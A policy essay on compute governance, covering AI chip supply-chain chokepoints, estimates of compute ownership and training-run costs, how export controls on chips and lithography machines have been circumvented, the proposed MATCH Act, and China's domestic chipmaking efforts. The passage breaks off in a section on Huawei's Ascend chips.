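# Compute chokepoints and the actors who could get around them

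## Compute chokepoints and how to count the actors who can get past them

Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models, and the hardware that supplies it. Most of it comes from AI chips, which are processors that do the same simple arithmetic many times in parallel. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of these chips working together for weeks or months. Very few firms can make them. Some stages of production have three suppliers and others have only one. A stage with so few suppliers is called a chokepoint, because whoever controls it controls the stages that follow.

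Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China, and together with several allies it restricts the machines and parts used to make them. The European Union's AI Act instead places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Rules like these and the bodies that enforce them make up a control regime. A regime works only to the extent that an actor (a state, company or group able to decide on its own to train or run a model) cannot get the compute elsewhere. Counting the actors who can is largely an empirical task that requires some knowledge of where chips come from, who has them now and how many a training run needs.

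### From design to user

Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design most of the world's AI chips. By late 2025 Nvidia accounted for about half the units sold and over 66% of the computing power in use, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that keeps public databases on AI hardware. Meta and Microsoft also design AI chips, though Epoch AI reports that they produce far fewer than Google or Amazon. Some older figures make chip design look more concentrated than it is. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) puts Nvidia's share above 90%, but only of data-centre GPUs (graphics processors adapted for AI), which exclude Google's and Amazon's in-house chips.

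Most of these designers own no factories and send their designs to TSMC, a contract manufacturer whose plants, mostly in Taiwan, make nearly all leading AI chips. Sastry and colleagues note that in 2020 TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for chips at 10 nanometres and below (a smaller number means a more advanced process), and Samsung had the rest. TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use very short-wavelength light to print the finest patterns on the silicon. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes these machines. The technology took several decades and billions of dollars to develop, which is one reason supply responds so slowly even when demand is very high.

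A fast processor is of little use without memory that can supply data quickly enough. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked beside the processor, comes mostly from three companies: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. It is also the most expensive part of the chip, making up about two-thirds of component cost by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). The stacks go to TSMC for packaging, which mounts memory and processor side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Conventional packaging cannot make the connections dense enough, so TSMC is a chokepoint in packaging too.

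A chokepoint need not be the stage that limits output at a given moment. Packaging limited AI chip production in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC then expanded its packaging capacity and memory became the limit, which Epoch AI expects to continue through 2027. Advanced processor wafers (the silicon discs that a factory cuts into chips) were a looser constraint because most of them go into phones, PCs and networking equipment. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together used only about 11% of world wafer capacity in 2024 and 2025.

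A restriction on HBM would affect almost only AI, since the same four designers used nearly all of the supply in the second half of 2025. A restriction on advanced wafers would have to single out the roughly one in nine used for AI and let the rest through. Timing also matters. In December 2024 alone, Samsung shipped an estimated seven million HBM stacks to Chinese customers before a new round of US controls closed that market.

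After packaging, finished chips go to many different server assemblers and then to data centres, sometimes through resellers. Nvidia and its competitors record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out that this customer can be an assembler rather than the company that will run the chips, so a vendor's sales records do not always show where a chip ended up. The data centre's owner may use the chips or rent them out over a network to users who never possess them. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest users in the world, own very little of the hardware they depend on. A regulator working through users would have to deal with all the customers of every cloud company, compared with a single company in lithography.

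### Why compute and not data or algorithms

The standard case for governing AI through its hardware comes from Sastry and eighteen colleagues at OpenAI, universities and policy institutes. Building an AI model takes data, algorithms, compute and skilled people. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is the easiest of these to govern because it can be detected, measured and withheld from particular users, and because so few firms produce it.

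Large training runs are detectable because they need thousands of chips in buildings with heavy power and cooling. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres above 100 megawatts existed in 2023. They acknowledge that an owner could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, though nobody has yet shown this for an AI supercomputer. They also note that finding a building does not reveal what runs inside it. Learning that would require the owner to monitor customers and report on them, which would reduce customers' privacy.

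A good is excludable if its holder can keep others from using it. The holder of a chip can do this by cutting its power or network connection, and while one actor uses the chip, nobody else can use the same capacity. Published data and algorithms are much less excludable because anyone can copy them almost for free. The paper's example is the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Chips are also easy to quantify, because an inspector can count them and each model has a known speed, memory and connection bandwidth. The paper contrasts this with talent, for which measures such as citation counts are poor. A concentrated supply chain strengthens the other three properties, since a few firms know where most of the chips first went.

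The argument holds up well as a comparison, but it does not establish that compute is easy to control in absolute terms. Whoever holds a chip can exclude others from using it, so a government has that power only while the chips' owners obey it. The paper itself lists as problems algorithmic and hardware progress, dangerous specialised models that need little compute, and the incentives that controls create for diversion (sending a chip to a user or country for which its export was not authorised) and for building a separate supply chain. Most of these were still possibilities when the paper was written in February 2024.

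### Who has the chips now

Chips differ so much in speed that counting units is misleading, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts them into H100-equivalents. The H100 is a 2022 Nvidia chip that was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. The conversion divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of the H100, so a Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. US export rules use a related measure, total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the bit length of the operation. An H100 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or twice as many at 8 bits, and scores about 15,800 either way. Both measures use peak speed, and two chips with the same rating can perform quite differently because of memory, networking and software.

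By the end of 2025, the world's chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The number of physical chips was also about 20 million, by coincidence. Perhaps 16 million H100-equivalents were running if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six. Epoch AI estimates that five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the total, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone held about a quarter.

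Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies held just over 5% of the world's AI compute, less than any one of the leading US owners. That figure leaves out smuggled chips and any capacity that Chinese firms rent abroad. A later estimate, in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, uses customs records and adds the chips China makes itself. By this estimate, about 10% of all AI compute since 2022 ended up in China and 72% in the United States. Smuggling may explain much of the gap between the two estimates for China, since Epoch's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents through 2025 is about 3% of the world stock.

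The use of AI chips is less concentrated than their ownership. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates of the computing power used by five leading developers at the end of 2025: about 1.7 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's AI laboratory and 600,000 for SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. The ranges are wide, especially DeepMind's, which runs from 1 to 2.5 million. The medians total about 6 million, which leaves roughly 10 million H100-equivalents running elsewhere. Advertising and recommendation systems use a good part of that, as do smaller developers and the many cloud customers who run published models.

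An actor outside a regime would have to draw from this pool, which is growing quickly. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so any fixed amount of computing power becomes a smaller share of the total.

### What an actor needs

An actor can train a powerful model outside a control regime if it has the money, a source of chips, the skill to use them and a low enough chance of being stopped. It needs all four, so a government with a large budget but no engineers does not count, and neither does a skilled research group that no cloud company will serve.

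The conditions are useful because a given rule usually affects only one or two of them. An export ban affects the source of chips, but it affects money only by raising the price and hardly affects skill. A duty on cloud companies to report large customers affects the chance of being stopped. How low that chance must be depends on the actor. A company with offices and bank accounts in the United States has a great deal to lose from prosecution there, while a state that trains a model on its own territory need not worry about prosecution and would mainly consider sanctions, sabotage or the loss of future supplies.

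Money and chips allow some arithmetic. The unit for the size of a training run is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. An H100 can do at most 9.89 × 10¹⁴ of them per second at 16-bit precision. In practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another, and 40% of the peak is a reasonable assumption for a well-run job. A hundred days contain 8.64 million seconds. One H100 then delivers

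9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.4 × 10²¹ FLOP.

Dividing the size of the run by this figure gives about 290 chips for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, 2,900 for 10²⁵ and 29,000 for 10²⁶.

Prices are less certain. The H100 cost about $34,000 at its release, according to Epoch AI, but a data centre also needs servers, networking and buildings. With those included, the data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, cost about $50,000 per H100-equivalent, based on Epoch AI's figures of $35 billion in capital costs and about 700,000 H100-equivalents.

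Large contracts give a rough range for rental prices. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, while its capacity grew from about 400,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents. If its capacity averaged about a million, it paid a little over $1.80 an hour for each H100-equivalent. Epoch AI notes that prices then rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, which would bring the rate to about $2.40. At the upper end, Anthropic agreed to pay xAI up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1, a data centre of about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. Attributing the whole sum to Colossus 1 gives $5.70 an hour, which must be too high because it leaves out the Colossus 2 capacity.

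| Size of run (FLOP) | H100s for 100 days | Buying the chips | Building the whole site | Renting for 100 days | Power draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 290 | $10 million | $15 million | $1.7–4 million | 0.4 MW |
| 10²⁵ | 2,900 | $100 million | $150 million | $17–40 million | 4 MW |
| 10²⁶ | 29,000 | $1 billion | $1.5 billion | $170–400 million | 40 MW |

The figures in the power column assume twice the H100's 700-watt rating per chip, since a data centre draws roughly twice as much power as its chips alone. Power use affects the chance of being stopped because sites that draw more are easier to spot. At 40 megawatts, even the site for a 10²⁶ FLOP run falls below the 100-megawatt class that Sastry and colleagues considered easy to spot, and a site for 10²⁴ FLOP draws no more than a modest commercial building.

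Several of the assumptions could change these numbers by a factor of two or more. Leading laboratories now do much of their training in 8-bit arithmetic, where the H100 is twice as fast, and an actor able to do the same might need only half as many chips. A longer run also needs fewer chips, and about 8,000 H100s would finish a 10²⁶ run in a year. However, a whole programme needs compute for more than the final run. Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went on experiments rather than final training runs. An actor starting from nothing would probably waste more than OpenAI did, though one who copies published methods would waste less. The table covers only one successful run, so its figures are a lower bound for a whole programme.

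The 29,000 chips are about 0.15% of the world stock of 20 million. A regime could track 99.8% of all AI compute and still miss enough for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. The smuggled compute estimated above would be enough for more than twenty such runs at the same time.

However, the 0.15% has to be in one place, or at least under one actor's control and on a fast network. Forty thousand chips scattered in lots of fifty among hundreds of small companies do not make a cluster, unless training across distant sites works much better than it used to. The leaked share therefore limits how much could go wrong, but how much is likely to go wrong depends on how far the leaked chips can be brought together. A cluster of forty thousand chips is no longer remarkable. The largest single site in Epoch AI's records had 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024 and 300,000 by June 2025.

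### How many developers have done it

Many more actors can afford to train models at this scale than have done it, so money is not the main obstacle. Renting the compute for a 10²⁵ FLOP run costs less than many companies spend on a single advertising campaign, and several hundred corporations and most sizeable governments could afford a 10²⁶ FLOP run.

Far fewer have done so. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* counted over 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP as of June 2025, and these came from a smaller number of developers, since the large ones release several models each. In searching for such models, Epoch AI concentrated on seven developers that it knew to have enough hardware: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance. Only ByteDance is Chinese. Being on this list doesn't show that a developer has trained such a model. The list is also not exhaustive, since it omits the start-up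 that made Inflection-2, one of the models Epoch used as a reference point for the search. Sastry and colleagues spoke in 2024 of "only tens of organizations" at the frontier, and that still seems the right order of magnitude for the number of developers that have passed 10²⁵ FLOP.

The public record is thinner for 10²⁶. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) lists xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model above that threshold. The largest run that Epoch knows of is Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶. Outsiders have had little data on the training of closed models since early 2025, so there is no firm count of the developers past 10²⁶. Hardware gives some indication of which developers could get there. SpaceXAI had the least compute of the five leading developers at the end of 2025, and by the arithmetic above it could have done about twenty runs of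 that size at once, so all five were capable of at least one.

The world's stock of chips could have supported nearly 700 simultaneous training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. In May 2025, Epoch's median projection was that about 30 models would exceed that threshold by the start of 2027, with 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. The total number of chips therefore doesn't explain why so few actors train such models. Most chip owners use their chips to serve customers or rank advertisements, and see no reason to spend a few hundred million dollars on a model that would be worse than one they can rent. Skill is probably the other large factor, though nobody has a good way to measure it. Neither factor is a control, so a regime cannot take credit for them. It also cannot rely on them, because an actor who wants a model that no foreign company can switch off has a reason to train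 one that the average chip owner lacks.

The group will grow in any case if the training thresholds stay where they are, because computation per dollar has doubled about every two and a half years. Better algorithms also let each actor do more with the same amount of computation. Epoch's median projection is more than 200 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2030. For the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models by the end of 2028.

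### Three aims that need different regimes

Whether a given way around compute controls matters depends on what the controls are for. Governments and researchers who favour them have at least three different aims, though they often speak as if they shared one. A workaround that defeats one aim may be harmless to another.

One aim is to keep a rival behind, which is the main purpose of the US controls on China. The controls meet this aim as long as the rival has clearly less compute than the country imposing them, even if the rival trains very large models. A leak of 29,000 chips would make almost no difference to that comparison, but a leak of 660,000 would raise China's total by around half. Epoch AI doubts that smuggling can reach the millions of chips needed to come close to the large US owners. The threat to this aim is a large volume of chips, from either a working second supply chain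 or licensed sales in the hundreds of thousands. Small actors don't affect it, so the controls could succeed completely even if a dozen companies in friendly countries passed 10²⁶ FLOP.

Another aim is to keep the number of capable actors small, whoever they are. People who worry about misuse, or about many developers racing each other with little time for safety work, tend to want this. For this aim, the number of actors above a compute threshold matters most, and the ratio between countries matters much less. A new group that acquires 29,000 chips adds one to the count, but a developer who already has a million can acquire the same number without changing it. Rented capacity becomes a central concern because it removes the need to buy a site, and so does anything that lowers the amount of compute required. Policymakers also have to choose the threshold and keep revising it. If they leave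 it at 10²⁶, the number of models above it passes 200 by 2030 on Epoch's median projection, and the number of developers, though smaller, probably rises too. If they raise it along with the frontier, they stop monitoring actors who can do what only the leaders could do before.

The most demanding aim is to stop everyone, for example through an international agreement to halt training above some size. The tolerable leak is then close to zero, and the 0.15% is the relevant figure. Such a regime must also bind the governments and companies that run it. Export controls cannot do this, because the five US companies with 71% of the stock do not need to import anything from a rival. The regime must also cover the 20 million H100-equivalents already sold, since a chokepoint gives control only over future chips.

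Even a perfect ban on training would leave existing models in circulation. Inference, the running of a trained model, needs far fewer chips than training, and Sastry and colleagues consider it extremely difficult to detect which computers are running a copy. Developers have published the parameters of many models as open weights, which anyone with suitable hardware can run or alter, and thieves could copy others. Sastry and colleagues therefore argue for controls on development, before there is a model to copy. Anyone who wants to stop every actor would have to put the controls in place before somebody trains the model, because afterwards an actor needs too few chips for any supply-chain rule to stop them.

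## Many chip designers, one maker of the most advanced machines

About a third of the AI computing power in use now comes from chips designed by companies other than Nvidia. According to Epoch AI, Google is the largest owner of AI compute, mainly because of its TPUs, the chips it designs for itself.

Chip design spreads easily because it needs mainly software, licensed blocks of circuitry and engineers. Software and intellectual property are much easier to move across a border than factory equipment. Around 2021, US companies had 96% of the market for chip-design software, but firms in China, Taiwan, South Korea and Europe held meaningful shares of design itself, according to Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV*.

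However, having more chip designers does not make the supply more independent, because Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD all depend on TSMC. A blockade of Taiwan would stop all four at once. They also compete for the same HBM, and until its makers expand production, most of what a new designer gets will reduce the supply to existing ones. Huawei is the exception, because SMIC, China's biggest chipmaker, makes its Ascend chips.

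A rule that TSMC has to follow covers all four designers, and any other actor that designs its own chip and needs a manufacturer. If a rule applied only to Nvidia, it would fail as soon as Nvidia's buyers could go to AMD or Google.

Few companies can do what TSMC does, partly because chip factories are expensive and take years to build. TSMC announced its first factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there at the end of 2024. By then it estimated that three factories on the site would cost more than $65 billion, or over $20 billion each. Lithography machines account for much of the cost of such factories. Samsung ordered about 20 EUV machines for a single factory in Pyeongtaek, at an estimated cost of more than 10 trillion won ($7.3 billion), according to The Korea Herald's *Why China's EUV ambitions are unlikely this decade*. The order is over a quarter of the roughly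 70 EUV machines ASML makes in a year.

Samsung and Intel own the same kind of machines as TSMC. TSMC leads because it runs its factories better, and that lead could shrink if either company improved. Rapidus, a Japanese company founded in 2022 with heavy government support, produced its first test transistors for a 2-nanometre process in 2025 and aims for mass production in 2027. If any of the three succeeded, chip designers would have another factory to choose from, but all three would still depend on ASML for the machines.

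### What an EUV machine does

Lithography is the step that prints the circuit's pattern on the chip. A factory coats a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive film, and a lithography machine projects the pattern onto it with light. Chemicals then wash away part of the film, and another machine etches the exposed silicon or metal underneath. The factory repeats this for dozens of layers. The wavelength of the light limits how fine the pattern can be.

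EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, about a fourteenth of the wavelength used in the previous generation of machines. To make it, the machine fires a laser at droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second, which turns the tin into a plasma at about 200,000 degrees Celsius. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine keeps the light in a vacuum and directs it with mirrors instead of lenses. Carl Zeiss, the German optics company that supplies the mirrors, takes months to make them. The machine weighs 180 tons.

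ASML sold 17 of these machines in the third quarter of 2026 for €4.1 billion, or about €240 million each, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity*. ASML expects demand for its lithography machines to exceed what it can make in both 2027 and 2028.

Nikon and Canon, the Japanese companies that once dominated lithography, both worked on EUV, but neither got it into production. Their main difficulty was having to pay for years of development before they had anything to sell. ASML built its first working prototype in 2001, and its customers sold the first chips made with EUV in 2019, according to Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025).

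Much of that time went into making the light bright enough. The light sources in ASML's early machines delivered up to 11 watts in 2012 and about 40 watts in 2013. Even 125 to 150 watts later proved too little for high-volume production. In 2012 Intel, Samsung and TSMC together put about €1.4 billion into ASML's research and bought shares in the company. With the largest future customers paying for ASML's development, a second supplier had little reason to continue.

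### Advanced chips from older machines

The older technology is deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography. Its most advanced version, immersion, puts a layer of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. ASML makes most of these machines too, though Nikon had about 9% of the immersion market in the figures Lin uses.

A standard formula gives the finest line that one exposure can print:

half-pitch = k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture.

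The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next. The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather, and k₁, which can't fall below 0.25, reflects the quality of the process. An immersion machine has a wavelength of 193 nanometres and an aperture of 1.35, which gives a half-pitch of about 36 nanometres. An ordinary EUV machine has an aperture of 0.33 and reaches a half-pitch of about 10 nanometres.

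The names of chip processes no longer match any dimension on the chip. In a "7-nanometre" process the closest wires are about 40 nanometres apart, and in a "5-nanometre" process about 30. Immersion machines can't print lines less than about 72 nanometres apart in one exposure, so a factory must use multiple patterning, splitting the finest 7-nanometre layers into two patterns and the finest 5-nanometre layers into at least three. EUV machines can print the same layers in one exposure.

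Each additional pattern needs its own coating, etching and inspection, and the machine has to align it with the previous one to within a few nanometres. Errors accumulate, so if fifty additional steps each spoiled 1.4% of the chips, about half would be lost. Reported yields suggest a similar loss. Industry insiders estimate that around 40% of the advanced chips China makes this way work, compared with a usual 80%, according to the Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. With half the yield and twice the exposures, a working 7-nanometre chip takes about four times as many exposures on its finest layers as it would with EUV.

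How much poor yield matters depends on how many chips an actor needs. About 60 processors the size of an H100 fit on one wafer. At 40% yield, 24 of them work, so making the 29,000 processors needed for a 10²⁶ FLOP run would take about 1,200 wafers instead of 600. Even at an assumed $20,000 a wafer, the extra wafers would add only about $12 million to a run that costs hundreds of millions. Chips from an older process are slower, so the actor would need more wafers than this, and it would still need memory. But poor yield would not stop a state with a working factory from training one very large model.

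It does much more damage to a country that wants to match the United States. A million such chips would take about 42,000 wafers instead of 21,000, and each wafer also occupies the machines for longer. An industry official told The Korea Herald that "the economics simply don't work" when a factory needs several exposures for what EUV does in one. That is true of a company competing on price, but a government that can't buy better chips may decide to pay the extra cost.

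Multiple patterning also has a limit. According to tportal's *Nizozemska od SAD-a preuzima kontrolu izvoza strojeva za proizvodnju čipova*, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in 2024 that Chinese companies could use DUV to make chips at 7, 5 and possibly 3 nanometres, but with worsening results that would make no economic sense. Most of China's advanced production is still at around 7 nanometres. David Dai, an analyst at the broker Bernstein, thinks Chinese chipmakers can't shrink their circuits further with the tools they have.

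### China's EUV prototype and other entrants

Going further would take an EUV machine, and China is trying to build one. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had completed a prototype in early 2025. It filled nearly a whole factory floor and could generate EUV light, but it had not yet made a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips in 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Reuters relied on a few anonymous sources, and neither the Chinese government nor Huawei, which reportedly coordinates the work, responded to its questions.

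ASML took 18 years to get from its prototype to commercial chips. To meet the 2030 date, China would have to do it in about five. Unlike ASML at the time, China knows the technology works, can study parts of real machines and employs people who helped build them. But Reuters' sources said the project had struggled to obtain optics like those made by Zeiss. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV researcher at Hanyang University, told The Korea Herald that the masks, protective films and light-sensitive coatings must also all work together with the machine. He considers a Chinese system for high-volume production unlikely within the next decade.

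Ahn's forecast is about high-volume production. A machine that breaks down often and processes a few dozen wafers a day would be useless to TSMC, but it might be enough for the several hundred wafers that one large training run requires. China could therefore have an EUV machine that matters for AI some years before it has a commercially viable one.

A separate Chinese effort gives some idea of how far China still has to go. In October 2026 Langdao Silex, a start-up with roots at Tsinghua University, displayed an EUV light source but didn't switch it on. The company claimed an output of over 15 watts. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* notes that the company seems to have measured the light at the plasma, before any mirror has collected it, so the figure overstates the usable power. Even taken at face value, 15 watts is roughly what ASML's suppliers had reached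 in 2012, seven years before the first commercial chips made with EUV. This is only weak evidence about the Shenzhen machine, whose power nobody has published.

Outside China, the new entrants are at an early stage. Russia's Institute for Physics of Microstructures has a programme to build EUV machines that use a wavelength of 11.2 nanometres, but its roadmap runs to the late 2030s. Substrate, an American start-up, announced in October 2025 that it was developing a machine that prints chips with X-rays from a particle accelerator. It had shown test patterns but no working chips. xLight, another American company, is developing a brighter light source for ASML's machines. If the light source worked, it would strengthen ASML's position.

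A second source of EUV machines would not by itself make a factory independent. According to Lin's figures, two Japanese companies make 96% of the equipment that coats wafers for advanced lithography, and US companies lead in most tools that deposit thin films. China has made more progress in etching. Its company AMEC supplies some of the tools for TSMC's 7- and 5-nanometre processes, but not those that etch the finest features.

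### How machines kept reaching China

The controls on lithography came in stages. The United States began pressing the Netherlands in 2018 to keep EUV machines out of China, and in 2019 the Dutch government blocked ASML's first sale there at the last minute. ASML says it has never sold an EUV system to a customer in China. Bakolia's *ASML Caught in US-China Chip Battle* reports that US officials worried in June 2026 that one had got there anyway, but ASML denied having shipped any.

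The restrictions on DUV machines came later, one group of models at a time. In 2023 the Dutch government began to require licences for the NXT:2000 series and more advanced models. That October the United States restricted two older immersion models, the 1970i and 1980i, citing their American parts. The Dutch government took over licensing for those two in September 2024.

Chinese companies bought heavily while they could. Their share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15% in 2022 to 40% in 2024. The Hindustan Times cites an estimate that the number of DUV machines in Chinese factories has more than doubled since the end of 2023, to 340 or more. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) values the machines bought between 2024 and early 2026 at more than $13 billion. Most of these sales were legal, so the failure lay in the rules and in the years between them.

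Enforcement also had gaps. US controls focused mainly on individual factories, so a company could buy equipment for an older plant. Lawmakers quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026) say that Chinese companies then moved such equipment to more advanced plants. A check at the time of sale can't detect a later move.

The second-hand market has the same weakness, because an export licence covers the first sale and gives a government little control over what later owners do. Reuters found that auctions in China were selling older ASML lithography equipment as recently as October 2025, and its sources said the Shenzhen prototype used components from older ASML machines and export-restricted parts from Nikon and Canon. Nikon declined to comment, and Canon said it was not aware of such reports. Former ASML employees can also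 take their knowledge abroad. They remain bound by confidentiality agreements, but the company has found these difficult to enforce in other countries, and European privacy law limits how far it can keep track of people who have left.

ASML also maintains many of the machines it has sold to China. A lithography machine needs regular calibration, spare parts and software updates, so the supplier keeps some influence over it for as long as it runs. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that yields in Chinese factories would start to fall within 12 to 18 months without ASML's maintenance, but gives no source for the figure. If the figure is even roughly right, servicing matters more than new sales, because China's two main memory makers have already stockpiled enough machines for three years of expansion, according to the same article.

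### What the MATCH Act would change

In April 2026, members of both parties in the US Congress introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, an attempt to close these gaps together. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version by 36 votes to 8 later that month, according to BillTrack50. Supporters have since tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, but Congress had still not decided by early December.

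The bill would replace controls on particular factories with controls on all of China. Exporters would need a licence to sell equipment the bill defines as a chokepoint anywhere in the country, and officials would deny applications by default. The bill as introduced listed DUV immersion machines and cryogenic etching tools, though Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* reported that an amendment removed the blanket ban on the etching tools. A company could no longer get a machine by saying it was for an older plant. Plants in China that foreign companies already own and run would be exempt from the country-wide rule.

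The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) would also require a licence for servicing at factories that make advanced chips. Its definition of servicing covers remote diagnosis, software updates, training and maintenance advice. The restrictions on these factories would also apply to any Chinese company that makes chipmaking equipment, so they would affect China's attempts to build its own machines as well as its chip production.

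Washington would first ask its allies to adopt matching rules. The House text gives them 240 days, with one possible 60-day extension, and the version offered in June as an amendment keeps those deadlines (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). The Senate bill allows 150 days and up to 90 more (Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*). After that, the Commerce Department would have to apply US rules to foreign machines directly. Under the House text, any controlled American content in a machine would give the department jurisdiction. ASML could hardly avoid US jurisdiction, since it makes its EUV light sources in San Diego.

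The Dutch government objects that a foreign legislature should not decide what a Dutch company may sell. Its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, has said that if the bill passes, he will ask the US administration not to enforce it. IO+ reports that under Chinese decrees adopted in 2026, foreign companies can face heavy penalties for breaking a contract to obey another country's sanctions. ASML might therefore have to break either American or Chinese rules. The Dutch objections affect how well the controls would work, because the nearby inspectors are Dutch and enforcement against ASML would be slow without Dutch help.

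### Whether denial speeds up substitution

Opponents of the bill also argue that it would defeat its own purpose. A Chinese chipmaker has little reason to accept a worse machine from a local supplier unless it can't buy from ASML, in which case it becomes that supplier's first customer. ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, made this argument in October 2026. Evidence for it includes Bernstein's estimate that local suppliers' share of chipmaking-tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026.

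In July 2026, a source confirmed that the state-owned company Shanghai Aishengna had begun mass-producing immersion DUV machines, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*. The company reportedly planned to make about five in 2026 and twenty in 2027. A ban on servicing ASML's machines in China might help it further. Lithos Graphein, a pseudonymous lithography specialist quoted in the Hindustan Times, expects that Aishengna would take over the stranded machines, hire ASML's local staff and learn from both.

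Substitution has been very slow even with strong incentives. ASML has sold immersion machines since the mid-2000s, so China's first ones come about twenty years later, and they need more testing and remain far from matching ASML's. Twenty Chinese machines in 2027 would be less than half of the 45 immersion machines that ASML sold in the third quarter of 2026 alone. China's EUV project began in 2019 and six years later had a prototype that could generate light but had not made chips. China was trying to build lithography machines long before the controls, through the state-backed company SMEE, founded in 2002, so the controls can't be the whole reason for its progress. A servicing ban wouldn't start reverse engineering either, because Reuters describes about 100 recent graduates already taking lithography machines apart.

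The loss of Chinese revenue is a weaker objection than it was. China accounted for 29% of ASML's sales in 2025, and the company expects about 20% in 2026. Demand exceeds supply through 2028, so ASML could probably sell some of the machines elsewhere. Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron would find this harder because they earn a larger share of their revenue in China.

Denying China these machines probably does make it develop substitutes faster, but the controls also gain years in the meantime. That tradeoff looks good for EUV, because China has no substitute and may not have one before the 2030s. The case for a DUV ban is much less clear, because China already has hundreds of machines and the beginnings of a domestic supplier. A ban would also restrict production of ordinary chips for cars and appliances, and China makes a large share of those. A ban on servicing would reduce output from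 the machines China already has, but perhaps only until Chinese engineers learned to maintain them.

Only a large state could get past the EUV chokepoint by building its own machines, and both China and Russia have programmes to do so. This would take many years of funding without a product, engineers who know the original machines, and the state's own suppliers of mirrors, coatings and other factory tools. Multiple patterning requires less, but it still takes many immersion machines, someone able to maintain them and a government willing to pay for the wasted wafers. China now has all three. A company or a smaller state could not realistically make its own advanced chips, so it would have to get finished ones from someone else.

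## Huawei's Ascend chips as a second source of supply

A state that wants its own AI chips needs a processor factory, a supplier of fast memory, companies that can package the two together, software that developers can work with, and customers who will accept a slower product while the rest improves. China comes closest to having all of these outside the American-led supply chain. Huawei, the Shenzhen telecoms and electronics company, sells its AI chips under the name Ascend and has the largest share of the Chinese market among domestic designers. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made about 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. Many of these chips contain foreign parts, so the totals overstate how independent the supply is.

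### The dies that TSMC made

An AI chip's processing circuits sit on one or more pieces of silicon called dies. The Ascend 910B has one large processor die, and the more powerful 910C has two. US rules have kept TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei since 2020, so outsiders assumed SMIC made these dies. In October 2024, news emerged that the research firm TechInsights had taken apart a 910B and found a die from TSMC. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments*, TSMC then stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that had ordered a very similar chip. Sophgo said it obeyed the law and had no direct business links with Huawei.

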